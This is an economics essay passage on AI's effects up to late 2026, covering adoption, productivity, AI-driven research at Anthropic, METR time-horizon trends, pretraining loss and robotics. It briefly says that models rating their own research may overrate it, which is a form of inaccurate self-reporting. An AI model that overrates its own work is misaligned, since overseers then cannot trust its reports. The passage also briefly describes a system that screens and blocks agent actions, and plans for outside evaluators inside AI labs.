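| Tasks that always need people | Possibly a few essential ones | None that growth depends on |
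| Doublings of technology from doubling research effort | About a third, for all ideas together | More than one for AI software, according to Forethought |
| Thinking and computing power in AI research | Each needs the other | Thinking can largely replace experiments |

The speed of automation is probably the most important factor over the next twenty years. With σ at 0.3, automating 90 per cent of the economy by cost would make it at most 2.7 times as large, but automating the last 10 per cent would remove that limit. Two people who accept the same equations can therefore expect very different lives for their children if one thinks the last tasks will be automated in 2035 and the other thinks 2075.

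Weak links delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers. Jones points out that a chain fails if any one link breaks, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could do enormous damage by helping someone hack the financial system, long before AI could run a hospital or build a house.

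## What has AI changed so far?

People who disagree about growth in 2040 can at least look at the same record of AI's effects up to December 2026. The easiest criteria to check are those for a general-purpose technology, starting with whether many people use AI.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, or about one person in seven. Electricity spread much more slowly, but factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the most from it, while a ChatGPT user needs only a phone and may want nothing more than a recipe.

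Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. In America, the Census Bureau put the share at about 10 per cent in the autumn of 2025. That figure rose to about 17 per cent within months, largely because the Bureau broadened its question from using AI to produce goods and services to using it in any business function. Both surveys count a firm as a user even if its only use of AI is one employee drafting letters.

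Hours of use are a better guide to how much people rely on AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that American workers spent about 5.7 per cent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025. That figure and the surveys of firms are about a year old, so both probably understate current use. AI meets the criterion of wide use, but much of that use still seems shallow.

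### Has growth left its usual range?

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has risen by an average of 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent since 1947. Over nearly seven years, the difference adds up to about 0.7 per cent of output, so growth remains within its usual range.

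In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. But ChatGPT didn't exist in 2020, so a fast quarter can easily have other causes. The Bureau had also first estimated this quarter's growth at 3.6 per cent. Output per hour at corporations outside finance rose unusually fast too, by 5.0 per cent over the year. This may be an early sign of AI's effects, though one year in one part of the economy is limited evidence.

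The Bureau doesn't break growth down by cause, so economists have to estimate AI's contribution. Baily and colleagues list field studies in which call centre staff became 14 per cent more productive with AI and programmers finished tasks 56 per cent faster. The gains are smaller in national figures because they affect only a small part of most people's week. Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI saved 1.6 per cent of all working hours, and that it could have raised American output per hour by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT's release, or about half a percentage point a year. The true effect is probably smaller, since people don't always use the time they save to produce more.

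Building AI has had a more visible economic effect than using it. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 per cent of the economy. Without AI, some of that money would have gone elsewhere. Building a data centre also adds to output even if nobody later finds a good use for it.

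AI could be doing more than the aggregate figures suggest if growth would otherwise have slowed. Output per hour rose by only 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. It has risen faster on average since then, but that period includes three years before ChatGPT. It is too early to judge whether AI will raise productivity once or make it grow faster permanently, because the two effects look alike while firms are still adopting a technology.

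### AI's share of AI research

AI is already a new method of invention in mathematics, where it has produced proofs that people had failed to find. It also does a large share of the work in AI research, but its effect on progress there is harder to measure.

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, which reports on the company's filing to sell shares. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models improved 45 times as fast, because a longer program isn't necessarily better and someone still has to decide what to build.

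Anthropic also estimates that AI led 26 per cent of its research in August, up from about 1 per cent early in the year (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings and may overrate their own work. But the 26 per cent could understate AI's effect, since Claude may be just as useful on projects that people lead.

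All this has led to further inventions, which is the remaining criterion for a general-purpose technology. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and the company had to develop a system to supervise them. The system screens each action before it happens, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Like the owners who rearranged their factories around electric motors, Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI, but most firms haven't yet.

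METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before, comes closer to measuring results. It relied partly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. If the estimate is right, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

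Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If each had contributed half the progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both thinking and experiments, and experiments need computing power. In Cotra's simple model, thinking and experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace with the same experiments takes nine times as much thinking (3²). Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess is that AI now multiplies researchers' work by ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

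Tripling the pace at which methods improve is hard to reconcile with experiments being a severe weak link, since with σ at one half even unlimited thinking would only double it. So thinking may replace experiments more easily than that value of σ implies, or AI may have contributed less than Cotra supposes. At the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, methods would need to improve just 1.6 times as fast, which is possible even with σ at one half.

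The public evidence doesn't settle whether AI progress has lastingly accelerated. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could instead see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The redacted evidence might not settle it either, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

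### Longer tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that AI's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software.

The horizons depend on how long people take, which METR can measure only roughly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62. The trend could also be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, who would have finished sooner than typical experts and made those tasks look shorter than they should.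 This possibility remains untested.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Early progress looked more impressive than it was because models needed little improvement to go from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. The growth since March 2025 doesn't have this problem, unless difficulty also barely rises with length across some of the longer tasks that METR has since added.

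A model with a long time horizon isn't necessarily good at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests. However, time horizons don't count the advantage of finishing sooner than a person, and they cover only public models, while AI companies have stronger unreleased ones.

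### Pretraining loss

Before a model learns to follow instructions, its makers train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year until February 2026 and by about 17 per cent a year afterwards (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

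Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this kind of prediction is the main source of AI's intelligence, and that most other techniques only put that intelligence to use. But models can improve a great deal with little change in loss. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reports that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. According to Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

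The sevenfold figure may therefore exaggerate how much progress has sped up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of ability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The cause of the faster fall is uncertain too. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fall should slow down again once OpenAI has caught up. The pattern may also be partly a measurement error, because OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen code for the test. AI clearly meets the criterion of continual improvement, but the loss figures are weak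 evidence that AI itself is causing the improvement.

### Work that needs hands

Robots are the best test of whether automation is spreading from mental to physical work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. This was a proof of concept. At that rate, a robot that made 500 attempts in a shift would fail 20 times, and someone would have to be there to sort out the parts.

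General-purpose language models can also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had several models attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, although it wasn't designed specifically for robotics. The simulation didn't include physical difficulties like worn joints or a wet floor.

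AI can do some physical work, but it hasn't taken over much of it, and any effect on factories is still too small to see in the national figures. Output per hour in American manufacturing fell by 0.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It has grown by 0.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 2.0 per cent a year since 1987.

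### Proofs and inspections

Mathematicians were using computers in proofs long before 2026. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the densest possible. The proof relied on a great deal of computation, and after about four years the referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to have computers check every step, which finished in 2014.

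But Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson had devised the argument and could explain it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, when hardly anyone understood it and a machine had supplied many of its ideas. People can now be sure that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. The ventilator changed the concept of death in a similar way, by separating two things that had nearly always gone together, though the change in mathematics affects far fewer people.

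Outsiders have also begun to inspect AI companies in new ways. Anthropic let METR examine confidential data about its research, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but warns that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. It is too early to know whether this will last, because the companies are acting voluntarily and can still withhold what they like.

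### General-purpose or revolutionary?

AI now meets the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology. It has probably also reached Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level of transformation in mathematics, since proving a theorem can't be undone. It has not changed life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it is not yet revolutionary in Garfinkel's sense, because people still do most of the work. In the US nonfarm business sector, people worked 0.2 per cent more hours in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

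At this stage, a revolutionary technology could look much like an ordinary general-purpose one. Both would first take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, while people moved to the rest. Growth could stay near 2 per cent in either case, as long as the remaining tasks held back total output. The difference would appear only later, when the revolutionary technology kept taking over tasks and the ordinary one stopped.

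The share of American business output that goes to workers fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This is consistent with machines replacing people, but the share had been declining for years before ChatGPT, and higher profits can lower it without any automation. A long fall in total hours worked while output kept rising would be much stronger evidence of replacement, provided people weren't retiring earlier or taking longer holidays.
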